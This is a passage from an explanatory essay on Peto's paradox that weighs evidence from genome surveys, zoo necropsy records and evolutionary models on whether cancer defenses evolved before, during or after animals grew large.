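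Even the early changes didn't occur in small animals. Mass rises roughly with the cube of length, so a whale one third as long as a 175-ton blue whale would weigh about 6.5 tons, more than an African elephant. Evidence from whales could show that defenses came before the most extreme growth, but to show that they came before large bodies, researchers would have to look much further back, to the ancestors of all whales.

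In *Concurrent Evolution of Antiaging Gene Duplications and Cellular Phenotypes in Long-Lived Turtles*, Glaberman, Bulls and colleagues (2021) found duplicated tumor suppressors in Galápagos giant tortoises. They report that large bodies, long lives and reduced cancer risk evolved "concurrently" in several turtle lineages. The reduction in risk may again be only a calculation from size and lifespan, which would make this weaker evidence than it sounds that tumor suppressors multiplied as bodies grew.

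### Do larger species have more copies?

Another approach is to compare many living species. If tumor suppressors multiply as a lineage evolves larger bodies, or afterward, large species should generally have more copies than small ones. If the copies come first, the link with size should be weaker. This comparison can't date a duplication.

Two surveys have counted known cancer genes in mammals: *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) and *The Evolution of Human Cancer Gene Duplications across Mammals* (Tollis, Schneider-Utaka and Maley, 2020). *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence* (Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to all protein-coding genes. *Comparative study of the evolution of human cancer gene duplications across fish* (Baines, Meitern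 and colleagues, 2021) did a similar analysis in fish.

| Survey | Genes | Species | Do larger species have more copies? | Do longer-lived species have more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caulin and colleagues | 81 cancer genes | 8 mammals | No | No |
| Tollis and colleagues | 548 cancer genes | 63 mammals | No | Yes |
| Matthews and colleagues | All protein-coding genes | 94 mammals | No single gene group | No single gene group |
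| Baines and colleagues | 715 cancer genes | 50 fish in the lifespan analysis | Only a weak trend | Yes for tumor suppressors, after allowing for oncogenes |

The first two surveys disagree about lifespan but not about size. Caulin and colleagues had only eight genomes, so one unusual animal could change the result. Heavier species had slightly fewer copies of some cancer genes, but this link disappeared when they left out the cow. Tollis and colleagues had far more species and could have detected a weaker link with lifespan. The naked mole rat, which is tiny but lives for decades, had the most cancer-gene copies in their survey. A long life raises intrinsic cancer risk much faster than a large body does, so it makes sense that a link with lifespan would appear first. Tumor suppressors could therefore have multiplied in a small, long-lived lineage that later grew large, although counts in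 living animals can't show that this happened.

The lack of a link between tumor suppressor copies and body size counts against the idea that animals generally gain copies as they evolve larger bodies. It's compatible with the copies multiplying before animals grew large, but also with copy number having little to do with size.

These surveys could also easily miss a few important genes. Caulin and colleagues modeled colorectal cancer in an animal with 1,000 times as many cells as a human. Requiring one or two more mutations before a cell became cancerous lowered the animal's risk to about the human level. One or two useful copies would barely change a total covering hundreds of genes.

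Caulin and colleagues also set aside evidence consistent with duplication before growth. They found five copies of *LIF* in the African elephant, seven in the rock hyrax and three in the small tenrec, and inferred that the gene had started multiplying before these animals' lineages separated. They concluded that it was unlikely to explain Peto's paradox, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain why an elephant needs better defenses than a hyrax. But if early duplications made later growth possible, we would expect small relatives to have them too.

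Matthews and colleagues tested nearly 30,000 groups of related genes, and none had a copy number that clearly followed body size or lifespan. Because they ran so many tests, each result had to meet a strict threshold. They also tested whether the same gene group followed size across all mammals, so they could miss a pattern in which elephants duplicated one set of tumor suppressors and sloths another. When they instead ranked all the genes by how closely copy number followed each trait, several sets of DNA-repair genes stood out for both size and lifespan.

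In their clearest results, species with more copies in 15 of the gene groups had lower malignancy rates, as did species with more copies in a set of 12 genes that limit production of TGF-β, a signaling protein that restrains early tumors but is abundant in many established ones. No single group was linked to the overall prevalence of tumors or of malignant tumors, which the paper treats as separate measures. The cancer figures for many species also come from only tens of zoo animals. If the result is right, extra copies can reduce malignancy in species of any size, so they could have protected small ancestors too. However, Matthews and colleagues excluded retrogenes, so their survey doesn't test the elephant's *TP53* copies.

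Fish are harder to interpret because their tumor suppressors and oncogenes tend to multiply together. Oncogenes are genes that can drive cancer, often mutated versions of genes that normally promote growth. Baines and colleagues found no link between lifespan and the number of either kind of gene on its own. When they included both in one model, lifespan rose with the number of tumor suppressors and fell with the number of oncogenes. The two counts are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate reliably, but the ratio of tumor suppressors to oncogenes also rose with lifespan. The researchers had no data on how often the fish got cancer.

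Some fish gained many extra tumor suppressors for reasons unrelated to their size. About 100 million years ago, the whole genome doubled in the common ancestor of salmon and trout, and similar doublings happened several times in the carp family. Of the fish Baines and colleagues surveyed, these have the most copies of tumor suppressors and also of oncogenes, the genes that promote cancer. The Atlantic salmon has one of the lowest ratios of tumor suppressors to oncogenes of any species in the survey. A lineage can therefore gain extra tumor suppressors long before it grows large and still be no better protected, if its oncogenes have multiplied too.

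## Do animals whose ancestors changed size quickly get less cancer?

Counts of tumor suppressors in living animals have not shown whether the genes multiplied before or after bodies grew. Butler and colleagues instead compared how much cancer a species gets with how much its ancestors changed in size. Among birds and mammals of the same weight, they found less cancer in species whose ancestors had changed more. That suggests some connection between cancer defenses and changes in body size. However, some of the researchers who collected the cancer records have since reanalyzed them and found no link. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show whether the defenses or the changes in size came first.

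### What "pathwise rate" measures

The cancer records come from *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), a survey of 16,049 necropsies led by Zachary Compton of Arizona State University. Most of the animals had lived in zoos and aquariums. Butler and colleagues could match the records with body sizes for 263 species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians. They used body mass for the birds and mammals, and body length without the tail for the other species, because few of those have recorded masses.

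The pathwise rate measures how much a species' ancestors changed in size. It is based on evolutionary trees from an earlier study, which stretched every branch on which body size changed more than expected for the branch's duration. A species' pathwise rate is the total length of the stretched branches from the root of the tree to that species.

Suppose three lineages all start at 1 kg. One grows to 10,000 kg, a total of four tenfold increases. Another grows to 100 kg and then shrinks back to 1 kg, which is two tenfold increases and two tenfold decreases. The last one stays near 1 kg throughout. The first two have changed by the same total amount, so they would have about the same pathwise rate, although one is now heavier than any living elephant and the other is the size of a guinea pig. The lineage that never changed would have a much lower rate. (This is a simplification, because the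 real figures come from a statistical model and not from adding up known changes.)

A high pathwise rate therefore doesn't mean that a lineage grew, or that it changed quickly at any particular time. Butler and colleagues overstate the result by discussing it under the heading "Getting Big Fast," and Lynch does too by describing it as a finding about birds and mammals that evolved large bodies rapidly.

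In a 2025 letter, Compton and colleagues objected that the rate of body-size evolution differs from the total amount. This matters less than it seems, because all living mammals have had the same time to evolve since their common ancestor, so a species with twice the total change also has twice the average rate. Their more serious objection is that the measure combines growth and shrinkage, which could affect cancer in opposite ways.

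### How much less cancer?

Butler and colleagues modeled the number of animals with tumors in each species, using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The model allowed for the number of necropsies and for the tendency of related species to be alike. For birds and mammals, the fitted model amounts to

expected malignancies ∝ n^a × M^0.158 × R^−0.811

where n is the number of necropsies, M is body mass, R is pathwise rate, and a is an exponent that the model estimates. Malignancies here are tumors that invade tissue, while "neoplasia" also includes benign ones.

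- Ten times the mass multiplies expected malignancies by 10^0.158, or 1.44, an increase of 44%.
- Twice the pathwise rate multiplies them by 2^−0.811, or 0.57, a reduction of 43%.

The 95% interval for the pathwise slope runs from −1.463 to −0.213, so the reduction at twice the pathwise rate could be between 14% and 64%.

The 44% increase for mass is far smaller than the tenfold increase that cell numbers alone would predict. Simons reads the same results as showing that malignancy rises from about 2.5% to about 7% of animals as mass increases roughly 3,000-fold.

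Without pathwise rate in the model, the slope for mass was 0.126, or 34% more malignancy for ten times the mass. Butler and colleagues argue that the slope is steeper with pathwise rate included because large species tend to have changed size more and therefore to have better defenses. Those defenses would hide part of the effect of size when the model leaves out pathwise rate. This explanation is reasonable, but the intervals for the two slopes overlap widely (0.029 to 0.221 without pathwise rate and 0.065 to 0.256 with it), so it is uncertain whether the slope steepens.

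### The elephant, the bat and the tiger

As an example, Butler and colleagues compare the long-haired fruit bat with the Asian elephant, which is over 30,000 times heavier. They associate high rates of size change with a 56% reduction in predicted malignancy for the elephant and 12% for the bat. These figures are model predictions, not measurements of how well either animal resists cancer.

We can use them to see how much of the elephant's protection the history of size change could explain:

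- By mass alone, the model predicts about 5.1 times as much malignancy in the elephant as in the bat (30,000^0.158).
- The two reductions lower this to about 2.5 times (5.1 × 0.44 / 0.88).
- If risk rose in proportion to mass, it would be 30,000 times.

Pathwise rate therefore accounts for a factor of two. The remaining gap, a factor of nearly 6,000 between 30,000 and 5.1, comes from the shallow slope for mass. If the model is right, most of large animals' protection comes from something that goes with being large, regardless of how much their ancestors changed in size. That protection also had to evolve, but pathwise rate doesn't show when it did.

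Butler and colleagues also write that the elephant has the expected malignancy of an animal only a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. But by their slope, an animal with a tenth of the elephant's mass would have only about 30% less predicted malignancy. A 56% reduction from mass alone would require an animal about 180 times lighter than the elephant, which is closer to a dog than a tiger. The comparison could still work if the tiger's prediction included a reduction of about 37% for its own history, but the main text doesn't show the calculation.

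Data on elephants can't settle the question. In their 2025 letter, Compton and colleagues cite estimates of malignancy in Asian elephants that range from 0.4% to 14.6%. Butler and colleagues found less malignancy in the species than they expected, but not exceptionally little. African elephants may get less cancer, since the cancer researcher Lisa Abegglen says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases of cancer* that her group has recorded even lower rates in them.

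### The pattern is missing in amphibians and reptiles

For amphibians, lizards and snakes, Butler and colleagues found no significant link with pathwise rate, and their estimates point the other way. Twice the pathwise rate went with about 2.5 times as many tumors of all kinds and 1.8 times as many malignancies. Both figures are very uncertain. (The printed interval for the malignancy slope, 0.716 to 2.795, must be wrong, because the same sentence gives a 15% probability that the slope is below zero. The lower end has probably lost a minus sign.)

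Butler and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from regeneration. Some amphibians can regrow limbs, which requires cells to multiply freely, so evolution may not have tightened their control of cell growth as it did in birds and mammals. A simpler explanation is the small sample, which had 94 species of amphibians and reptiles before they removed outliers, compared with 169 birds and mammals. Still, if changing size generally led to better defenses, we would not expect the estimates to lean toward more cancer.

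### How strong is the evidence in birds and mammals?

The result for malignancy is stronger than that for neoplasia. Butler and colleagues call a slope significant if the probability that it has the opposite sign is below 5%. This is looser than the usual requirement that the 95% interval exclude zero, because that interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. The slope for neoplasia was −0.528, with a 2.7% probability of being positive, so it met their standard even though its 95% interval (−1.022 to 0.017) includes zero. The slope for malignancy had a 1% probability of being positive, and its whole 95% interval is below zero.

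A follow-up by Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*, suggests why the two results differ. It analyzed benign and malignant tumors separately. The slope for malignant tumors was −0.944, so doubling the pathwise rate was associated with 48% less malignancy. The slope for benign tumors was −0.210, with an interval from −0.760 to 0.356, which is compatible with no effect. They propose that, because benign growths rarely kill, evolution improved defenses against the spread of tumors.

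If Butler and colleagues are right, the defenses may not be the kind that earlier genome studies looked for, because a tumor suppressor that repairs DNA or kills damaged cells should prevent many benign tumors too. But the intervals for the two slopes overlap, and the team doesn't report a direct test of the difference. The follow-up also uses the same cancer records as the original study, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

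Butler and colleagues excluded 11 species because they were far from the model's predictions. Five were birds or mammals: the African pygmy hedgehog, the ferret, the brown rat, the chicken and the budgerigar. All are small, and at least two get a great deal of cancer. According to *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, 63% of the ferrets had tumors, and the budgerigar had the highest malignancy of any bird or mammal in Butler and colleagues' data. Excluding small animals with a lot of cancer strengthens the appearance that cancer increases with size. Inbreeding can raise cancer risk in domesticated animals, which could justify excluding them, but that was not the reason for these exclusions. This is a minor concern because Butler and colleagues report similar results with all 11 species included.

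Age is a bigger problem. Cancer rises steeply with age, so a species whose zoo animals die young will appear to have good defenses. Butler and colleagues had usable ages at death for only 12 birds and 49 mammals. Age at death did not significantly predict malignancy there, and neither did maximum lifespan in a larger subset. They conclude that age doesn't explain their results. But since age does affect cancer, a test that finds no effect is probably too weak to rule out much. We would also need to know whether the link with pathwise rate survived in these smaller samples, which the main text doesn't report.

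Other traits may also explain part of the link. Compton's survey found less cancer in species with longer pregnancies, and Butler and colleagues didn't include pregnancy length in their models. If mammals whose ancestors changed size a lot also tend to have long pregnancies, some of the apparent effect of pathwise rate could be due to pregnancy length. Pregnancy length could not explain the result in birds.

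Butler and colleagues report that body mass and pathwise rate explain 69% of the variation in tumors. But their model also includes the number of necropsies, and pathologists find more tumors when they examine more animals, so some of the 69% reflects sample size.

### Does cancer increase with size at all?

The pathwise result comes from the same model as Butler and colleagues' better-known claim that larger species get more cancer. Other researchers have reached different conclusions about size and cancer, sometimes from the same data.

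Lynch's commentary compares five studies, starting with Abegglen and colleagues (2015). Another is a preprint first released as *Cancer prevalence is remarkably low in turtles* (Bulls, Platner and colleagues, 2022). Dujon, Biro and colleagues later reanalyzed seven published datasets in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025).

| Study | Data | Method | Does cancer increase with body size? |
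|---|---|---|---|
| Abegglen and colleagues | 36 mammals | Logistic regression | No |
| *Cancer risk across mammals* | 191 mammals | Phylogenetic regression on percentages | No, for deaths from cancer |
| Bulls and colleagues, 2022 version | 604 species | Binomial model of counts | Decreases in mammals; tumors increase in birds, lizards and snakes |
| Bulls and colleagues, 2024 version, as Lynch reports it | 1,060 species | Binomial model of counts | Only in amphibians |
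| *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* | 292 species | Phylogenetic regression on percentages | Yes, but for malignancy only after allowing for length of pregnancy |
| Butler and colleagues | 263 species | Poisson model of counts | Yes, in all four groups |
| Dujon and colleagues | Seven datasets | Binomial model of counts | Malignancy increases in mammals and amphibians, not birds; deaths from cancer decrease in mammals |

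Lynch attributes much of the disagreement to methods. Ordinary logistic regression treats related species as independent, so it counts four species that inherited the same defense as four observations instead of one. Regression on percentages assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, but cancer percentages can't go below zero and many are exactly zero. Models of counts avoid that problem, but different count models also give different results. Bulls and colleagues' results changed between two versions of the same preprint, after they added more species.

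Some of the disagreement is about wording. Butler and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously found a link between body size and malignancy, and Lynch also lists Compton's survey as finding none, although its abstract reports one. Carlo Maley, one of the survey's authors, complained to Science Media Centre Spain that Butler and colleagues had missed it. The estimates are fairly close. Simons calculates that malignancy increases by 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in mass in Butler and colleagues' analysis. The figure for Compton's survey is 0.65, or 2.9 after allowing for pregnancy length.

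Small samples make all of these estimates fragile. Compton's survey includes species with as few as 20 necropsies. If 5% of a species' animals have malignant tumors, 20 necropsies will find none about 36% of the time. Dujon and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping each species' observed percentage and shuffling the numbers of necropsies among species. Malignancy still increased significantly with mass in 42 of 50 shuffles for mammals, but in only eight for birds. The mammal result is therefore fairly sturdy, but there is weaker support for Butler and colleagues' claim that it holds equally for birds.

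The decrease in cancer deaths is relevant to how defenses evolve, because natural selection acts on tumors that shorten lives or prevent reproduction. Larger mammals may get slightly more tumors but die of them slightly less often. Dujon and colleagues suggest that a tumor may have to grow bigger to kill a large animal, or that zoos give large animals better care. If better care is the reason, the pattern is not evidence for or against evolved defenses.

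### A reanalysis finds no link with pathwise rate

Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) made the most direct challenge in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, a letter responding to the follow-up study. They reanalyzed the same data with the methods of their original survey and found no significant link between pathwise rate and malignancy in either birds or mammals.

They call Butler and colleagues' statistics "deeply flawed." They say the model gives every species the same underlying cancer rate, and each predictor then adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers, regardless of how many animals were examined. In Poisson regression, predictors normally multiply the expected count, so doubling the pathwise rate would lower an expected count of 1 to 0.57 and an expected count of 10 to 5.7. The model also includes terms that let species differ for reasons other than size and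 pathwise rate.

A narrower version of the criticism could be right. Butler and colleagues let the model estimate how the number of tumors increases with the number of necropsies. If the exponent a in the formula above is 1, ten times as many necropsies will find ten times as many tumors, which is correct. If it is 0.9, they will find only about eight times as many, and species with large samples will appear to have less cancer than they do. If those species also have unusually high or low pathwise rates, the error could affect the slope. The main text doesn't report the exponent.

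The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Compton and colleagues used percentages, which both Lynch and Dujon and colleagues consider unsuitable for these data, and analyzed 87 mammals and 76 birds separately. Both choices make a real effect harder to detect, and Compton and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might show a relationship. Their result means that finding the link depends on the method, but it doesn't rule the link out.

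The obvious next step would be to add pathwise rate to a binomial model like the one Dujon and colleagues used. That model would use the actual counts and could not predict more tumors than animals. For now, the link between pathwise rate and malignancy is a tentative finding from a single collection of zoo records.

### Three ways to explain the link

If the link is real, changing size may have caused better defenses to evolve. As a lineage grew, more animals would have died of cancer before they could reproduce, and those with better defenses would have left more offspring. Nunney (2012) describes this kind of selection in *The real war on cancer*. Butler and colleagues mostly favor this explanation, and write in the follow-up that selection suppressed malignancy in lineages whose size was changing rapidly. Defenses would then have evolved alongside larger bodies, or after them if the defenses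 lagged.

This explanation works for growth but not for shrinkage, which pathwise rate also counts. A shrinking lineage has less need for new defenses. It might still have little cancer if it kept its old defenses, as birds could have done in Erten and colleagues' simulation, but those would date from before the change in size. Maley told Science Media Centre Spain that the result surprised him because he would expect a lineage that had recently grown to have more cancer until its defenses matched its new size. If fast growers have less cancer today, most of them must already have evolved those defenses.

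Alternatively, good defenses may have come before large bodies and made it easier to change size. The abstract of a talk on Butler and colleagues' results, *Peto's legacy is strong, but there is no paradox across terrestrial vertebrates*, describes the reduction in cancer as "permitting" birds and mammals to grow larger. The early burst of tumor-suppressor duplications in the ancestors of sloths and armadillos would fit this explanation. But relatives that inherited the same defenses and never changed size would then have little cancer despite low pathwise rates, which would weaken the correlation that Butler and colleagues found.

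It is also possible that many lineages grew quickly and the poorly defended ones died out. Zoos can only hold descendants of the survivors, and these animals would look well defended even if growth had never caused new defenses to evolve. This explanation would be compatible with any of the three orders.

In the follow-up, Butler and colleagues also measured how fast each lineage had diversified, meaning how fast it gained new species minus how fast it lost them. This allows a rough check of the extinction explanation. If cancer often drove lineages extinct, those with more cancer should have diversified more slowly. Bird lineages with more cancer had instead diversified faster, and in mammals there was no link. This counts slightly against the extinction explanation, although a high rate of new species could hide many extinctions, and extinctions are hard to estimate from a tree of living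 species.

Analyzing growth and shrinkage separately would help distinguish between these explanations. If defenses lag behind size, species that recently shrank should have the least cancer for their weight and species that recently grew should have the most. If species that grew long ago also have little cancer, their defenses must either have caught up or have been there from the start. Researchers can't tell which from cancer records of living animals, because they would have to date the defenses on the branches of the evolutionary tree where the animals grew.

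## Why would evolution build defenses before, during or after growth?

Cancer records of living animals can't show when a defense evolved, but we can ask which orders natural selection could produce. Selection acts only on the animals alive at the time, so it can't favor a gene that lowers the fitness of small animals just because it would help their larger descendants. If a defense came before growth, it had some other benefit, barely lowered fitness, or spread by chance. Defenses that came during or after growth are easier to explain, because growth raises the risk of cancer and the benefits of better defenses then outweigh their drawbacks.

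### How growth leads to better defenses

A cell that escapes the controls on division leaves more descendants than its neighbors do, so selection within the body favors cancer cells in the short term. Selection among animals favors better defenses, because animals that have them leave more offspring. In *Lineage selection and the evolution of multistage carcinogenesis*, Nunney (1999) argued that animals have repeatedly gained controls on cell growth in this way. He pointed out that each type of cancer involves its own characteristic group of genes and that no single group controls them all. We wouldn't expect this pattern if animals simply inherited one ancient set of defenses.

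Cancer that kills an animal after it has finished reproducing has little effect on how many offspring it leaves. In *The population genetics of multistage carcinogenesis* (2003), Nunney therefore expects the number of tumor suppressors in a tissue to depend on how vulnerable the tissue is before reproduction. In the human retina, a single tumor-suppressor gene, *RB*, prevents a childhood cancer. Nunney calculates in his 2012 review that one such gene is enough for a tissue of up to about ten million cells if they mostly stop dividing once the tissue has grown. Larger tissues need more, as do tissues that keep dividing, such as the gut lining. He puts the likely range at one to five per tissue, so defenses should improve in a few distinct steps.

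Researchers can test the first part of this argument, that growth raises cancer risk until defenses improve, within a single species. A meta-analysis of 11 large studies, cited in Nunney's review, found that cancer risk rose by about 10% in men and 14% in women for every extra 10 cm of height. Nunney would expect roughly that increase from the extra cells.

### A gene copy that pays only in a larger animal

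Animals in a hypothetical 10 kg species have a 1% chance of dying of cancer before they reproduce. A mutation gives some of them an extra copy of a tumor suppressor, which halves that risk but lowers their fitness by 0.7% in other ways, perhaps by killing healthy cells. The lower cancer risk raises their fitness by only 0.5%, so carriers do 0.2% worse than other animals and selection removes the copy.

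Now suppose that body mass doubles for reasons unrelated to cancer, and that the risk doubles to 2%. The same copy saves 1% and still costs 0.7%, so its carriers do 0.3% better and it spreads. In general, selection favors a copy if

r × h > c

where r is the risk of dying of cancer before reproduction, h is the share of those deaths that the copy prevents, and c is its cost. Here the copy pays once the risk passes 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4%.

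After the copy has spread, the risk is back at 1%, and a further copy with the same effect would not pay until the animals grew again:

| Stage | Body mass | Extra copies | Cancer deaths before reproduction | Net effect of one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 kg | 0 | 1% | −0.2% |
| Animals grow | 20 kg | 0 | 2% | +0.3% |
| Copy spreads | 20 kg | 1 | 1% | −0.2% |
| Animals grow | 40 kg | 1 | 2% | +0.3% |
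| Copy spreads | 40 kg | 2 | 1% | −0.2% |

Strictly speaking, every defense in this table comes after the growth that made it worthwhile. We can estimate the lag for a new gene copy that gives a 0.3% advantage in a population of 10,000 animals. Most such copies disappear by chance while they are still rare, and a standard approximation gives each one only about a 0.6% chance of spreading. If copies arise as often as Nunney estimated for the elephant's *TP53* retrogenes (1.1 per million per generation), a successful one would appear about every 7,600 generations. It would then take about 5,000 generations to reach nearly all the animals. At 25 years per generation, the wait and the spread together take roughly 300,000 years.

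Genome studies could not detect a lag that short in the elephants' family because the branches of its evolutionary tree are too long. Biologists would record the defense as evolving *alongside* growth. In the 39 million years before mastodons and elephants split, body mass doubled on average once every five to seven million years, so defenses had ample time to keep up. They could have fallen behind if most of the growth came in short bursts, or if useful mutations were much rarer than in this example.

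### A large improvement leaves room for later growth

The invented copy only halves the risk. A single change could do much more, as the formula behind Caulin and colleagues' model of colorectal cancer shows:

P = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k)^(Nm)

P is the chance that the animal gets the cancer, u is the chance that a stem cell gets a particular type of cancer-promoting mutation each time it divides, and d is the number of divisions so far. A cell needs k different mutations to become cancerous. The colon has m crypts (tiny pits in its lining), each with N stem cells.

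For a 90-year-old person, the formula works out as follows:

- With u at 3 in a million and a division every four days, a stem cell has about a 2.4% chance of carrying any particular one of the mutations.
- The chance that it carries all six is 0.024^6, or about 2 in 10 billion.
- With 120 million stem cells, the person's risk is about 2.5%.

A blue whale with 1,000 times as many stem cells as a person would almost certainly get colorectal cancer by the same age. But each additional mutation that a cell needs to become cancerous makes cancer about 41 times less likely. Requiring one more mutation would lower the whale's risk to about 45%, and requiring two more would lower it to 1.5%, which is less than a person's. In a second model, which lets stem cells die and replace one another, requiring one more was enough.

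This suggests how a defense could come before most of an animal's growth without any foresight. Suppose a lineage grows just enough for selection to favor a defense that makes cancer require one more mutation. Once that defense has spread, the animals could have about 40 times as many cells before their risk returned to its earlier level. The Tethytherian duplications could have worked like this, since they were in place in a 300 kg ancestor whose descendants grew to several tons.

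Extra gene copies may not be this effective. Caulin and colleagues warn that a mutant copy of a tumor suppressor can interfere with the normal ones, so an extra copy may not add a full step to the path to cancer. Their models also leave out that partly mutated cells tend to multiply, which makes the next mutation more likely. Roche, Sprouffske and colleagues (2012), in *Peto's paradox revisited: theoretical evolutionary dynamics of cancer in wild populations*, modeled how selection changes the rate at which tumor suppressors fail. They found that protection should not improve in proportion to body mass, and that the relationship has a threshold.

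Some effective defenses would leave no extra tumor suppressor copies to count. In Caulin and colleagues' first model, either a 3.2-fold lower mutation rate or stem cells that divided every 13 days instead of every four would protect the whale about as well as requiring two more mutations for cancer. Fewer stem cells would not be enough, because the whale's cancer risk would be 96% even with only one in each crypt.

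### What do extra tumor suppressors cost?

Whether selection favors an extra copy depends on its harms as well as its benefits, and experiments on mice differ widely on how harmful it is. Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002) tried to insert a small mutation into one copy of *TP53* in mice but accidentally deleted more than half of that copy (*p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*). The remaining fragment seems to have made the normal copy more active.

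Only two of the 35 mutant mice had tumors, both small, while more than 45% of normal mice developed life-threatening ones. Yet the mutants' median lifespan was 96 weeks, compared with 118 for normal mice. The mutants looked normal at 12 months, but by 18 months nearly all had lost weight and developed hunched spines. By 24 months they had weak bones, thin skin and shrunken organs. The deletion had also removed at least one neighboring gene, which might have contributed to these problems. But a second strain with a different *TP53* alteration showed several signs of early aging too, so *TP53* is still the most likely cause.

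García-Cao, García-Cao and colleagues (2002), in *‘Super p53’ mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response*, bred the mice that resisted tumors and aged normally. They added whole copies of the p53 gene, along with long stretches of the surrounding DNA that included its control regions. The review *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* reports that such mice lived longer than normal if they also had an extra copy of the tumor suppressor *Arf*.

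If an extra, normally regulated copy gives protection without any drawback, it is puzzling that most mammals have only one *TP53* gene. Such copies may rarely arise, because the duplication has to include the control regions. Or the extra copy may have a drawback too small for an experiment to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 49.3%, researchers would need about 80,000 mice in each group. Laboratory mice also have plenty of food and few infections, so they may not show a harm that would matter in the wild.

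Lifespan also matters, because a long-lived animal benefits more from an extra copy of *TP53* and is harmed more if the copy is badly regulated. Overactive *TP53* did mice no visible harm in their first year, and many wild mice don't live that long. An elephant reproduces for decades, so it would have many fewer offspring if it aged prematurely or got cancer in middle age.

### How other genes could make a copy affordable

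Better regulation could therefore make an extra tumor suppressor worthwhile even if the animals never grew larger. In the invented example, at a risk of 1%, the extra copy's 0.7% harm outweighs its 0.5% benefit. If a change in another gene reduced the harm to 0.3%, the benefit would outweigh it and the copy would spread at the original body size.

The duplicated *TP53* regulators that Vazquez and Lynch found in elephants might have reduced the harm from extra *TP53* copies in this way. But Vazquez and Lynch haven't shown that the extra regulators restrain *TP53*, and any that made it more active would have increased the harm.

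Something else would also have to explain why the regulators spread, because selection could not have favored them as preparation for *TP53* copies that didn't yet exist.

### Why a defense might still come first

In some circumstances, a lineage can grow only if it already has the defense. Suppose that doubling in mass raises the animals' fitness by 0.8%, perhaps because fewer of them fall to predators. Starting from a 1% risk of cancer, there are four possibilities:

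| Change | Benefit of size | Cost of the copy | Effect of cancer | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | +0.8% | – | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Copy alone | – | −0.7% | +0.5% | −0.2% |
| Both together | +0.8% | −0.7% | 0 | +0.1% |
| Growth when the copy is already common | +0.8% | Already paid | −0.5% | +0.3% |

Neither larger size nor an extra tumor suppressor copy benefits the animals by itself, although they would be slightly better off with both. The lineage stays small unless the copy becomes common for some other reason. If size brought a benefit of 3% instead, the animals would evolve larger bodies without the copy, and selection would favor the copy afterward. So the order depends partly on how beneficial large size is.

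Biologists call a trait a preadaptation if it evolved for one reason and later became useful for another. Long life could plausibly produce preadaptations to large size, because it raises cancer risk even in a small animal. Caulin and colleagues found 63 copies of *FBXO31*, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, in a 10 g bat that can live for 34 years. No other mammal in that database had more than one. Nobody has shown that the extra copies prevent cancer, but if they do, a large descendant of this bat would inherit a defense that evolved in a tiny animal.

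Studies of rodents suggest that long life and large size often call for different defenses. In work that Nunney's review describes, Seluanov and colleagues measured telomerase activity in 15 rodent species. Telomerase rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, and cells without it can divide only a limited number of times. The capybara and the beaver, the largest rodents, had almost no telomerase activity in their body tissues, while all the small rodents had high levels. Among the species with active telomerase, cells from longer-lived animals multiplied more slowly. The cells of the long-lived naked mole rat also stop dividing unusually quickly when crowded.

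The telomerase result is evidence against this defense having evolved before rodents grew large. Capybaras and beavers are distant relatives, so Nunney concludes that they must have evolved it separately. If early rodents already had it, all the small species in the study would have had to inherit it and then lose it. The comparison can't show whether the large rodents switched off telomerase while they were evolving larger bodies or afterward.

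A copy can also spread early by chance, but only if it barely reduces fitness. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, chance outweighs selection when the copy reduces fitness by less than about 0.005%. In a population of 100, the limit is about 0.5%. Large animals usually have smaller populations, so slightly harmful copies should spread by chance more easily after a lineage has evolved large bodies. If most of the elephant's *TP53* retrogenes spread by chance, as Nunney argues, its large size may have made that easier even though the copies were not a response to cancer.

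### Could larger bodies bring their own protection?

Peto suspected that whatever allowed humans to become large and long-lived also happened to protect them from cancer. In that case, defenses would improve alongside growth without separate selection for them. Nunney objects that a side effect would be unlikely to offset the extra risk so closely in so many species.

Metabolism is one candidate explanation, since the cells of large species generally use energy more slowly. In *Resolving Peto's paradox*, Nunney modeled this along with four evolved defenses and rejected metabolism as a complete explanation, because a slowdown large enough to explain the differences between species would conflict with how cancer rises with size within a species.

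In *A mechanistic interpretation of patterns in mutation risk across biological scales*, De and Vibishan (2026) simulated a tissue growing from one cell to a set size, with cells that matured through several stages and stopped dividing in the last. Larger tissues collected more mutations under some settings but not others, and faster maturation generally led to more mutations. Using an earlier model, Erten and Kokko had predicted that larger animals would evolve slower maturation. Together, these results suggest that the changes needed to build a larger body could also remove some of the added risk. But De and Vibishan's simulation ends when the tissue is fully grown, so it leaves out mutations acquired during decades of adult life.

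### When growth outruns defenses

Large dog breeds may have outgrown their defenses, as da Silva argued. According to Nunney's review, *Cancer selection* (Leroi, Koufopanou and Burt, 2003) cited the high rate of bone cancer in large dogs as evidence that growth raises cancer risk. A 1966 estimate put the increase at more than 150-fold in dogs over 35 kg, but bone cancer may be a special case because large breeds keep growing for longer. In a study of 82 breeds, the share of deaths due to cancer of any kind rose steeply up to 30–40 kg and then leveled off. Nunney attributes the leveling to the shorter lives of large dogs. If a cancer needs three mutations, a 60 kg dog that lives nine years has (60/35) × (9/11)^3, or 0.94 times, the risk of a 35 kg dog that lives 11 years. A 5 kg dog that lives 13.5 years has only 0.26 times the risk, because small breeds probably still have the defenses of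 their larger ancestors. In da Silva's more recent figures for modern breeds, the share continues to rise up to 50 kg.

### Lineages that failed leave no genomes

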